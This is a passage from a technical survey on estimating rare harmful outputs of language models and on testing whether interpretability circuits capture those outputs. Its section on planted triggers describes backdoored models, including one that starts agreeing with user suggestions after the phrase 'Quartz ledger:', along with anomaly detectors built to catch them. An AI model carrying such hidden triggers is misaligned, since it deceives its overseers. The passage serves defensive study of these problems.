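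The comparison left out queries for which the 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful reply, so it provides little evidence about the smallest estimates, one of which was 5 in a trillion. Nor is an estimate of zero reassuring, since Angell and colleagues estimated a rate of zero for Qwen2.5-7B on one harmful question and 14% on a paraphrase of it. The method also depends on an automatic judge. If the unsafe model never produces some kind of harm that the original can produce, the estimate will usually be too low, without any warning.

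Liu and colleagues generate many replies in parallel from the original model, without using a second model. They pause at intervals and sort the unfinished replies into groups by the model's internal activity. Suppose there are 100 unfinished replies, each with a weight of 0.01, and two look suspicious. The method might continue 50 copies of those two, with a weight of 0.0004 each, and only 50 of the other 98, with a weight of 0.0196 each. If five of the suspicious copies and none of the other replies end up harmful, the estimated rate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.002. The total weight of each group stays the same, so the estimate is right on average however badly the groups are chosen, although bad groups make it noisier. Researchers can also reuse the same replies with a different definition of harm. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a more general framework for making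 such estimates and exploring what the rare replies look like.

These methods could make it possible to estimate the event log ratio with far fewer samples. After generating harmful replies with an unsafe model, researchers can compute each reply's probability under both the original model and the circuit, and use the same replies to estimate both rates. Testing Explanation 3 would then no longer require millions of samples. However, researchers would still have to define the circuit's ablation for every token of a long reply, and an unsafe model tuned to resemble the original might not produce harmful replies that are likely only under the circuit.

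### Estimating rates down to one in a billion

Much of this work builds on the benchmark in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024). The rarity is in the inputs, despite the title. The model always outputs its top token, and the task is to estimate how often a random prompt makes it choose a particular one. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) illustrates why this matters with a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032.

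Wu and Hilton used three small language models with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random prompt, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or of English words. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion prompts of each kind to establish the true rate of each output token. They then selected up to 256 tokens per kind with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each estimator about 65,000 runs of the model. With that many runs, ordinary sampling would almost always give an estimate of zero.

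Two of their estimators use importance sampling over prompts. One adjusts the probability of each prompt token separately, using gradients to identify which tokens raise the target's logit. The other takes a random walk through whole prompts, favouring those that give the target a high logit, so it can also find tokens that raise the logit only in combination.

The other two methods extrapolate from the activity on ordinary prompts. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit. The better one, quadratic logit decomposition, splits the final internal activity on each prompt into two parts. It assumes the parts are independent and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 real samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones.

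Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true rate p with the Itakura–Saito loss, p/q − log(p/q) − 1, which depends only on the ratio p/q. The table gives the average loss over the eight kinds of prompt, and lower is better.

| Estimator | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
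| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, but the estimates were still rough. On the four-layer model, the random walk's typical error was about a factor of 5, compared with 14 for a constant guess. These figures make the methods look somewhat better than they are, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's outputs with a curve fitted to the true rates of other tokens.

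They remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find prompts that trigger the behaviour, which can be impossible. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. In *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024), the Alignment Research Center also looks for methods that do not depend on finding inputs that trigger the behaviour.

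Much of this carries over to rare replies on a fixed prompt. The importance-sampling formula is the same, with sampled replies in place of sampled prompts. Formally, one can also treat the random numbers used in sampling as part of the input, which makes a sampled reply a fixed function of its input. The specific search methods do not transfer as easily. Quadratic logit decomposition relies on differences in activity between prompts, but on a fixed prompt the activity is the same in every run until the first token of the reply is sampled. The probability of a single token on a fixed prompt needs no estimate, though, because one run of the model gives it exactly.

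*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) also distinguishes estimators that vary the prompt from those that vary the reply. Its method varies the prompt and needs no access to the model's internals. It breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. If 10% of prompts lead to fairly long replies, and 10% of those lead to very long ones, then very long replies have a rate of 1%. Further steps reach much smaller rates. The method estimated the rate of extremely long replies with as few as 200 evaluations. But the prompts come from an artificial distribution, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates in actual use.

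### How much worse an underestimate is

The Itakura–Saito loss could also score explanations. For small probabilities, it equals the two-group KL divergence from explanation to model, divided by the explanation's rate. This division removes the probability weighting that hides the error in Explanation 3, which therefore has a loss of 992. But an explanation that overstated the harmful answer a thousandfold would have a loss of only 5.9.

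Whether to penalize underestimates so much more than overestimates is a choice, and it can determine which method scores best. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a family of losses with an adjustable asymmetry. One setting gives almost the same loss as Itakura–Saito, and another penalizes a thousandfold error about equally in either direction. They also add a small constant that keeps the loss finite when an estimate is exactly zero, which happens often with importance sampling over prompts. Wu and Hilton's adjustment also handled zero estimates, but it needed the true rates, which nobody would have in practice.

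Parulekar and Liu tested a new estimator on Wu and Hilton's benchmark. It searches the space of internal activity, moving in stages towards activity that produces the target token. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, it beat all the earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. Quadratic logit decomposition did better when underestimates were penalized heavily, because it tends to overestimate.

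They also calculated how uncertain the benchmark's true rates are. Even 4.3 billion prompts contain only about four occurrences of a one-in-a-billion event, so the reference value has a standard error of about 48%. Anyone who tests an explanation's predictions at such rates will be similarly uncertain about the model's true rates.

### Forecasts from small tests

Developers sometimes want to know about events too rare to appear in any test they can practically run. Jones and colleagues forecast such events from the replies to a small set of queries. They measure each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model shows the target behaviour in response. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but the highest ones grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases.

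Their method converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and fits a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the number of queries. Suppose the highest expected probability is one in a million among 100 queries and one in 10,000 among 1,000. Then −log p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, the highest probability will be about 0.2% among 10,000 queries and 1.7% among 100,000. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, and holds for many distributions but not all.

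To test this, Jones and colleagues used Claude models from 2024 and generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the results for 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten of the actual value in 72% of cases. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

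Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence per substance, which takes little compute. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues instead sampled whole replies and checked them for a keyword, and the forecasts remained accurate. Angell and colleagues present their importance sampling as a way to avoid relying on a fixed sentence. Jones and colleagues did not test whether their forecasts hold when users start asking different kinds of questions, and the forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries. The forecasting method also uses only the model's outputs, so an accurate forecast isn't evidence that anyone understands the mechanism.

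### Explanations as a way to estimate rates

The Alignment Research Center, a research organisation that Hilton belongs to, has come closest to proposing a test of explanations by rare events. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes judging an explanation by whether it lets an algorithm estimate a network's average output at least as well as sampling does. Hilton presents this "matching sampling principle" as a formal definition for mechanistic interpretability. If the network's output is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, its average output is the probability of a catastrophe.

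The simplest form of the principle is that every network has an explanation, no longer than roughly the network's own description, that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output. In the time it takes to run the network n times, the algorithm must achieve a squared error no larger than the variance of the output divided by n, which is what n random samples would achieve. The algorithm must also reason from the network's structure instead of generalising from samples, a condition that the Alignment Research Center admits it cannot yet formally define. An explanation could simply contain the right answer, so the full version of the principle requires accurate estimates across many randomly chosen contexts.

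One example shows how using an explanation's structure could take far fewer runs than sampling outputs directly. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, and the explanation establishes that they are independent. The probability of the catastrophe is then 10^−18. Direct sampling would need about 10^18 runs to observe it once, but estimating the three conditions separately takes about 3 million runs.

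Matching sampling is a weak requirement for rare events when n is small. At a rate of 0.001, the variance of a single run is about 0.001, so the expected squared error from sampling n runs is about 0.001/n. Explanation 3 is off by about 0.001, so its squared error is about one in a million, which is no larger than sampling's as long as n is below about 1,000. With so few runs, sampling would often find no harmful reply either. But the principle covers every budget, so Explanation 3 would fail it with more runs.

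These explanations also differ from circuits in that they may be as large and as hard for people to read as the network itself, because only the estimating algorithm has to use them. Someone who wants to understand a harmful behaviour, and not just know how common it is, would need something more.

So far the strongest results concern networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) approximate how the distribution of activity changes from layer to layer by tracking its averages, variances and higher-order statistics, without running any inputs through the network. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, their estimates were more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. The advantage grew as the event became rarer.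 However, trained networks have far more complicated structure than random ones, and a language model's prompts do not follow the simple bell-curve distribution that these calculations start from.

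## Rare prompts that an average hides

Under any of these measures, an average over many test prompts can look good even if the explanation fails completely on a few of them. Suppose a model can give only two replies, one safe and one harmful. On 99 of 100 prompts, it gives the safe reply with probability 0.999. The hundredth prompt contains an unusual phrase, and the model gives the harmful reply with probability 0.999. An explanation that leaves out the effect of the phrase predicts the safe reply with probability 0.999 on all 100 prompts.

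| Measure | Hundredth prompt | All 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Top-answer agreement | 0% | 99% |
| Logit difference, safe minus harmful | 6.9 (model: −6.9) | 102% recovery |
| KL divergence (nats) | 6.89 | 0.069 |
| JS divergence (nats) | 0.685 | 0.0069 |

The average KL divergence is lower than the 0.078 that Conmy and colleagues measured for the published greater-than circuit. With an ablated baseline of zero, recovery exceeds 100% because the explanation predicts the safe reply on the one prompt where the model doesn't give it.

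Explanation 3 in the running example was hard to catch because its error concerned an improbable reply. Here every measure detects the failure on the hundredth prompt, but averaging hides it, so looking at prompts individually helps much more than using a finer measure. The average does limit how many prompts can go badly wrong. Because KL divergence is never negative, a mean of 0.078 means that at most 1.1% of prompts can have a divergence of 6.9 or more, which still allows a failure on one prompt in a hundred.

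### Percentiles and worst cases

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked at percentiles and maxima instead of means. They tested the published circuits for the John-and-Mary, greater-than and docstring tasks with resample ablation, which replaces the activity outside the circuit with activity from another prompt. For each task, they ran all one million combinations of 1,000 prompts and 1,000 replacement prompts. In a second version, they paired prompts as in the original datasets, so a John-and-Mary prompt and its replacement had the same place and object and differed only in the names.

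| Task and pairing | Mean KL | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary, any pair | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| John and Mary, matched pairs | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Greater-than, any pair | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Greater-than, matched pairs | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Docstring, any pair | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Docstring, matched pairs | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |

Divergences are much higher when any pair is allowed, because the replacement prompt then has a different place and object as well as different names. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend this by arguing that, under the published explanation, the choice of name doesn't depend on the place or object. That makes the test fair, but its mean of 5.15 nats is already high enough to reveal the problem. The matched pairs are a better example of a misleading average, since the worst case is more than 15 standard deviations above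 their mean of 0.59. In all ten bad matched cases that the paper lists, the model gives the right name and the circuit repeats the wrong one.

With unrestricted pairs, six of the ten worst John-and-Mary cases involve a kiss or a necklace, and the other four involve a basketball. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso speculate that some parts outside the circuit become active only when the object is romantic. The dataset contains just eight objects, so the pattern is tentative, although the circuit also did especially badly on kisses and necklaces when they grouped all the prompts by object. In the docstring task, seven of the ten worst cases share one replacement prompt, which has an argument called `file`, and the circuit predicts `file` in all seven.

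In the greater-than results, the circuit and the model can share a top answer when KL divergence is high and differ when it is much lower. With unrestricted pairs, their top answers match in all ten of the worst cases, although the divergence is above 5. Most of these prompts start from the year 1694, which leaves only five valid endings, while the replacement year allows almost any. The circuit still ranks 95 first but probably spreads its probability over many more endings. With matched pairs, the top answers differ in six of the ten worst cases, although the divergence is only about 0.6. After 1520, for example, the model's top answer is 30 and the circuit's is 21, and both are valid.

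*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* argues that extreme scores on individual prompts are largely benign when the score is a ratio. Suppose changing the prompt shifts the model's probability difference by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.05. The ratio is 5, which looks very bad, but the shifts differ by only 0.04. On another prompt the shifts might be 0.80 and 0.60. That ratio is a respectable 0.75, but the error is 0.20, five times as large. This is a good reason not to rank prompts by recovery. It doesn't apply to the percentiles above, because KL divergence isn't divided by the size of the model's shift.

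### How many prompts a percentile needs

A percentile calculated from a sample can be too low by chance. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso correct for this by taking a slightly higher value from the sample. To bound the p-th percentile with n independent draws, they sort the divergences from low to high and take the one at position k = ⌈(p + ε)n⌉, where ε is a small safety margin. This value falls below the true percentile only if at least k of the draws do. Each draw does so with probability p, so the number of such draws follows a binomial distribution, and

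P(the bound holds) = P(Binomial(n, p) ≤ k − 1).

A sample of 1,049 draws is enough to bound the 99th percentile with 95% confidence and a margin of half a percentage point. The bound is the sixth-largest divergence in the sample. About ten draws are expected to come from the worst 1% of the distribution, and the bound would fail only if five or fewer did. The calculation works for any metric and makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

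However, the draws have to be independent, and the million combinations made by pairing 1,000 prompts with 1,000 replacements are not independent. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest treating them as 1,000 draws, which gives about 93% confidence for the same percentile and margin.

A bound on the 99th percentile also leaves the worst 1% of prompts unexamined. An explanation that matched the model perfectly except for a total failure on one prompt in 200 would have a 99th-percentile error of zero. They calculate that estimating the 99.9th percentile to within 0.05 percentage points, with 99.9% confidence, takes 31,236 draws. Drawing more samples doesn't help with prompts that the test set can't contain. They expect the circuits to do worse on unfamiliar inputs, and ask what would happen with a prompt in which Mary plans to give someone an atomic bomb.

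*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses proof instead of sampling. It describes circuits whose outputs provably stay within a fixed distance of the model's for every input, even the worst one, in a continuous region around chosen examples. But each region includes only small numerical changes to a known input, and adding an unusual phrase to a prompt is probably too large a change to fall inside one.

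### Circuits and the model's own mistakes

Prompts that a model gets wrong are a natural example of rare prompts. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 John-and-Mary prompts. The researchers measured agreement separately on those 884 and on the prompts the model got right, with the two names as the only candidates. They compared the published circuit with three circuits found by automatic methods: ACDC; EAP-IG, which estimates each edge's importance from slopes averaged between the altered prompt and the original; and Edge Pruning, which learns through training which edges to keep. All three methods used KL divergence over the full vocabulary to match the model. The results with mean ablation were as follows.

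| Circuit | Size | Recovery | Correct choices matched | Mistakes matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 26 heads | 96% | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 117% | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 99% | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | about 260 edges | 149% | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The published circuit agrees with the model on about 98.8% of all prompts but misses 85% of the model's mistakes. Using the whole distribution to find a circuit did not prevent this. The model made mistakes on only 135 of the 13,000 prompts used for discovery, so an average KL divergence gave those prompts about 1% of the weight.

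Giving the mistakes more weight is an obvious remedy, but it reduces agreement on correct choices. In a separate test of ACDC, giving mistakes half of the total weight raised agreement on them from 9.3% to 37.0% and lowered agreement on correct choices from 98.7% to 91.0%. On 100,000 prompts with the original share of mistakes, the reweighted circuit would match about 245 more mistakes and about 7,600 fewer correct choices. Using 500 mistakes and 500 correct prompts for discovery had a similar effect, with 44.2% agreement on mistakes and 91.4% on correct choices.

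Rarity doesn't fully explain why a circuit matches some answers poorly. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2 2B gave wrong answers to 38% of the prompts used for circuit discovery. A circuit with 1% of the model's edges matched 80.3% of the model's correct choices but only 54.4% of its mistakes.

The docstring task is a counterexample. The model gets 35% of its prompts wrong, and with mean ablation the EAP-IG circuit matched 69.4% of the model's mistakes and 65.6% of its correct choices. Circuits found with KL divergence can reproduce mistakes, then, although this one is mediocre at matching both mistakes and correct choices. A small gap between the two figures isn't a good sign in itself. For the published docstring circuit, switching from mean to resample ablation reduced the gap from 41 percentage points to 8, mostly because agreement on correct choices fell from 77.1%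 to 47.2%.

### Near ties or missing parts

These figures count top answers, and when a model makes a mistake, its leading answers often have nearly equal probabilities. A circuit could therefore contain every important part and still fail to reproduce many of the model's mistakes, because small errors in the logits can change the top answer.

But if those errors were equally likely to favour either name, a circuit would still reproduce at least half of the mistakes, because a random disturbance is no more likely to reverse a preference than to keep it. With mean ablation, all four circuits reproduce fewer than half, so their errors systematically favour the right name.

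The researchers also compared mistakes with correct choices on which the model's top answer had the same lead, to within 0.1 logits. They found matches for 805 of the 884 mistakes. If closeness to a tie were the only problem, and errors went in both directions, the gap between correct choices and mistakes should disappear in these pairs.

| Circuit | Gap, mean ablation | After matching | Gap, resample ablation | After matching |
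|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 84.3 | 80.1 | 50.5 | 31.3 |
| ACDC | 85.5 | 79.8 | 66.8 | 56.8 |
| EAP-IG | 57.4 | 39.5 | 46.4 | 21.6 |
| Edge Pruning | 86.9 | 81.9 | 76.0 | 67.0 |

Matching removes only 5% of the published circuit's gap with mean ablation, but more than half of the EAP-IG circuit's gap with resample ablation. In some of the multiple-choice tests, it removes the whole gap. For a circuit with 2% of Llama-3.1-8B's edges, agreement was 80.0% on all correct choices, 46.7% on correct choices in the matched prompts, and 54.9% on mistakes.

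Even a gap that remains after matching might have a simple cause. Suppose the ablation adds 0.5 to the right name's lead on every prompt. A mistake with a lead of −0.3 becomes a correct choice at 0.2, while its matched partner moves from 0.3 to 0.8 and stays correct. The circuit would then fail to reproduce many of the model's mistakes but reproduce all of its correct choices, even though its only error is a constant shift.

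*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* includes an experiment that helps to rule this out. The researchers searched for attention heads missing from the published circuit that would bring back the mistakes if restored, with a penalty for losing correct choices. They added 63 rules, each restoring one head at one position in the sentence. On 26,000 new prompts, agreement on mistakes rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct choices fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. The extended circuit matched 137 more mistakes and 106 fewer correct choices. When the researchers shifted the published circuit's logits towards the wrong name by a constant, chosen to lose the same number of correct choices, it matched only 20.4% of the mistakes.

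Some of the improvement comes from the circuit being larger, since random extensions with the same structure matched 29.3% of the mistakes at the median and 41.3% at best. But most of the 61-point gain seems to come from the particular heads the search selected. The downside was larger on a further 5,200 prompts, at 0.85 percentage points.

On the 137 recovered mistakes, the restored heads pass information about the object to the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name, which then fail to block the wrong name. Copying this changed signal alone into the published circuit made it output the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts. Replacing the information about the object with that for "snack" switched the extended circuit to the right name on 107 of them. Five heads in the first layer also contribute by changing how the right name is represented before later heads read it. Copying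 that change alone reproduced 35 mistakes.

For the published John-and-Mary circuit, most of the gap comes from missing parts and little from near ties. Both this study and the worst cases in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* suggest that the object matters, though the published explanation treats it as irrelevant. The cause is less clear for the other circuits, and near ties may be the entire problem for some of the multiple-choice questions. Measuring the KL divergence or the error in the logit difference on the mistakes alone would avoid the threshold and make these cases easier to judge.

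### Sorting the prompts that an explanation handles

One can also look for groups in the results instead of choosing a group, such as mistakes, in advance. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) do this in *Bucketing the Good Apples* for explanations tested with interchange interventions. They treat each input as a point in a graph and connect two inputs if swapping the relevant activity between them gives the predicted answer in both directions. They then search for a large group in which at least 98% of pairs are connected. The explanation works within this group, and the remaining inputs need a better one. They also train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

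Li and colleagues first applied this to a GPT-2 small model they had trained to compute "(A and B) or C". One location in the network seemed to store the final answer, with an IIA of about 78%. The well-explained group consisted mostly of inputs on which "A and B" was false. On those inputs the final answer equals C, so the location apparently stored only C. They recovered the whole formula by adding "A and B" as a separate variable and repeating the procedure.

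In a second test, Gemma-2 2B read ten statements, such as "John fills a cup with beer", and answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. Only 24% of pairs were connected. The hypothesis worked for the first three positions and the last one, but mostly failed for the six in between. A classifier using the model's internal features could pick out new inputs on which interchange intervention accuracy was 98%.

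A high score within a group can also be nearly uninformative. Li and colleagues tested whether one part of Llama-3.1-8B's activity stores the language spoken in a city. Overall IIA was 14.3%, but it was about 98% within each of two groups, English-speaking cities and Spanish-speaking cities. Swapping the language of one English-speaking city for that of another should not change the answer, so activity that had no effect on the answer would pass this test too. They conclude that the activity they found does not represent language in general.

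The method has two weaknesses on rare prompts. Li and colleagues start by discarding every input that the model answers incorrectly. Their 98% threshold also allows rare failures. If 1% of the inputs in a group fail with every partner, about 98% of the pairs (0.99²) still succeed, so the search can place those inputs in the well-explained group. Ranking inputs by how many of their own interventions succeed would expose them.

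*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) sorts prompts earlier, before finding the circuits. It groups prompts by which edges seem to matter for each one, then finds a separate circuit for every group. It does this because a single circuit often fails on variants of its own task. Of 136 pairs of variants, such as active and passive sentences, only 43 had circuits that each worked on the other variant. On a list task like the one above, a Qwen2.5-7B circuit for the first position had a recovery of 93% there and 27% for the eighth.

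An average can easily hide a circuit's poor recovery on rare prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit found on the list task had a recovery of 60% on that task and 12% on addition. If one test prompt in a hundred were an addition problem, average recovery would fall only to 59.5%. Rai and colleagues also found that a circuit from an equal mixture of the two tasks did well on both, with recoveries of 70% and 92%, largely by combining edges from the two separate circuits. Including a behaviour in the data can bring the parts of the model it uses into the circuit, but someone has to know about the behaviour or sample enough prompts to include it.

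### Planted triggers

The most direct test would use a model with a known rare behaviour. Researchers can plant one by training a model to change its behaviour when a prompt contains a trigger phrase. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a model that answers factual questions and ignores wrong suggestions from the user, but agrees with whatever the user suggested if the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:". It does so on nearly all triggered prompts, while its accuracy on ordinary ones stays at about 88%. Nobody could find the phrase from the ordinary answers, so an explanation that left it out could match every one of them.

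No published experiment seems to plant a rare trigger, omit it from an explanation and compare which scores detect the omission. The closest is a check in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, which trained small language models to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token of the prompt. Under one rule the model copies a token from the prompt, and under the other it uses a memorised table. The paper confirmed in six models that the rules relied on different components. Circuits found for one rule averaged 99.9% accuracy on it and 57.7% on the other, where guessing would give 50%.

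The two rules were equally common, so the experiment did not test rare prompts. But if the second rule applied to one prompt in a hundred, the same circuits would average 99.5%, and at one in ten thousand, no ordinary test would detect the loss. The omission was easy to detect only because the researchers knew both cues and tested them separately.

Other work with planted triggers addresses different questions. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces the circuit for a nine-token Latin phrase that makes an 8-billion-parameter model switch from English to French. It measures the logit difference between French and English on triggered prompts, so the explanation is about the trigger from the start. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) planted 12 triggers in image networks to test whether interpretability tools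 helped people identify them. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) continued that work and reported that people chose the right trigger from eight options 49% of the time. These results measure how useful the tools are and don't show which faithfulness score to trust.

Mechanistic anomaly detection doesn't require finding the trigger beforehand. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses a set of trusted inputs on which the model behaves normally and checks whether each new output depends on the same mechanisms. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) also trains detectors on trusted data, aiming to catch unusual behaviour the first time it appears in use. Such a detector could flag a prompt to which an explanation doesn't apply, but only after someone has sent it.

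Comparing whole distributions might help testers find a trigger earlier. A tester who changes a prompt word by word can see the harmful reply become more likely long before it becomes the top answer, and Wu and Hilton's random walk through prompts used this kind of signal. But if the trigger works only when the whole phrase is present, the tester may have no gradual increase to follow.

Without an experiment on planted triggers, a model's mistakes are only a stand-in for dangerous behaviour. Mistakes are easy to find because researchers know the right answers, and many are probably near ties between answers that slight changes would reverse. A planted trigger, by contrast, can produce its response almost every time and may rely on parts of the network that are inactive on ordinary prompts. An explanation could reproduce all 884 of GPT-2 small's wrong names and still miss a trigger that was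 in none of the 100,000 prompts.

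## Predicting how the distribution changes under an intervention

A tester can change a prompt or a value inside the network and check whether the explanation predicts the resulting output distribution, called a counterfactual distribution. This is harder than matching the model's outputs on the original test set, because two possible causes may always occur together there, and then the tester can't tell from the data which one matters.

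Suppose the model in the running example always runs with a developer's instruction to refuse dangerous requests, and two explanations predict its four probabilities exactly. The instruction explanation is that the harmful answer (D) is rare because of this instruction. The training explanation is that D is rare because of how the developer trained the model, and that the instruction has no effect. Both explanations get a perfect score on every measure as long as every prompt includes the instruction. The table shows what might happen when a tester deletes the instruction.

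| Reply | Model before | Model after | Instruction explanation, after | Training explanation, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, direct answer | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B, hedged answer | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C, refusal | 0.099 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.099 |
| D, harmful answer | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.001 |

The harmful answer becomes 50 times as common. Someone who trusted the training explanation might have removed the instruction without expecting any harm. The KL divergence of the training explanation rises from 0 to 0.16 nats, but top-answer agreement stays at 100% because the direct answer is still the most likely in every column. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) also tests predictions under interventions, but it compares only top answers, so it would miss an error like this one.

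### Summarising before or after the intervention

An explanation usually has fewer variables than the model, so comparing their counterfactual distributions requires a way to translate between the two. A tester can intervene on the model, record its output distribution and then summarise it in the explanation's terms. The tester can also translate the intervention into a change to one of the explanation's variables and then run the explanation. If the explanation is right, both methods give the same distribution.

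Zennaro, Drávucz and colleagues (2023), in *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions*, measure the gap between the two routes by the Jensen–Shannon (JS) distance, following earlier work by Eigil Rischel:

error = JS distance(intervene then summarise, summarise then intervene).

Suppose the summary merges direct and hedged answers into "answers". With the instruction removed, the model's summarised distribution is 0.90 answers, 0.05 refusals and 0.05 harmful replies. The training explanation predicts 0.90, 0.099 and 0.001. The JS divergence between the predicted and actual distributions is 0.019, so the JS distance (its square root) is 0.14. The instruction explanation has an error of zero.

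The overall abstraction error is the largest error over all the interventions considered, so averaging cannot hide a rare failure. If the training explanation were exactly right about nine other interventions, its average error would be 0.014, but its overall error would still be 0.14.

A summary can have a low abstraction error and still be useless because it discards too much. In *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, Zennaro and colleagues describe a laboratory that wants to simplify its model of smoking and lung cancer. One simplification has an error of about 0.385. Another reduces the whole model to a single variable with only one possible value, so its predictions can't be wrong and its error is zero. Merging all four replies in the running example into "some reply" would also reduce the error to zero.

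A second proposed measure is meant to detect this. It translates the explanation's prediction back into the model's original terms and compares the two distributions there. If an explanation predicts only "some reply", the translation has no basis for dividing the probability, so it assigns 0.25 to each of the four replies. The JS distance between this and the model's distribution of 0.60, 0.30, 0.05 and 0.05 is 0.33. A summary used for safety purposes should at least keep harmful replies in a separate category.

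The worst case also covers only the interventions that someone includes. Zennaro and colleagues consider every pairing of a set of variables to change with a set to observe. The number of pairings grows roughly as 4 to the power of the number of variables, so ten variables give about a million. Including more interventions can also make the chosen explanation worse for a particular purpose. In one simulation, they wanted a simple model and a detailed one to agree on how often lung cancer occurs under three environmental conditions. When they chose the mapping between the models by its worst case over a broad set of interventions, the models' lung cancer rates differed by 22 to 28 percentage points, compared with 12 to 18 when they used a narrower set.

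These models have a few variables with a few values each, but a language model has far too many possible interventions to try them all. The largest error that testers find is therefore only a lower bound on the worst case.

### Training on counterfactual distributions

Some researchers use counterfactual distributions to build explanations instead of testing them. *CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) explains classifiers that take an image and text, such as one that flags offensive memes. A small language model writes an explanation, and a copy of the classifier's final layers has to reproduce the classifier's decision from the language model's output.

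The training minimises two KL divergences between the classifier and the copy, along with other losses. The first compares their ordinary output distributions, and the second compares their output distributions after an interchange intervention on a random 20% of the neurons in both. The paper illustrates the calculation with made-up probabilities for three labels.

| | Classifier | Copy | KL divergence (nats) |
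|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | 0.10, 0.82, 0.08 | 0.20, 0.65, 0.15 | 0.071 |
| After the intervention | 0.56, 0.24, 0.20 | 0.36, 0.33, 0.31 | 0.083 |

(The paper's values, 0.031 and 0.036, match these if its logarithms are to base 10.) The classifier and the copy have the same top label in both rows, so comparing only top answers would show nothing to improve. KL divergence still falls as the copy's distribution gets closer to the classifier's.

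Bandyopadhyay and colleagues call matching the ordinary outputs "simulation" and point out that it doesn't guarantee the same behaviour under interventions. Adding interventions to the training improved their results in most cases.

This loss differs from abstraction error mainly in how it combines errors across interventions. Training reduces the average error over random swaps, so a large error on an unusual swap may have little influence, whereas the largest error determines abstraction error. The loss also uses KL divergence instead of JS distance, but this difference is less fundamental, since Zennaro, Drávucz and colleagues use JS distance to learn mappings between causal models.

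A low loss in *CAuSE* also concerns the copy of the classifier, which the system discards after training. Only the explanation in words remains, and the loss does not show whether a reader could use it to predict the classifier's behaviour.

### Scoring a predicted probability

A reader can use an explanation to predict the probability of some behaviour, but each run of the model shows only whether the behaviour occurred. A scoring rule assigns a number to a predicted probability once the outcome is known. Let q be the predicted probability, and let y be 1 if the behaviour occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The two most common rules, written so that lower is better, are

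log score = −log q if y = 1, and −log(1 − q) if y = 0;

Brier score = (q − y)².

For a predicted probability of 0.8, the log score is 0.22 if the behaviour occurs and 1.61 if it doesn't. The Brier scores are 0.04 and 0.64. With more than two possible outcomes, the log score is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred, and the Brier score is the sum of the squared errors for all outcomes.

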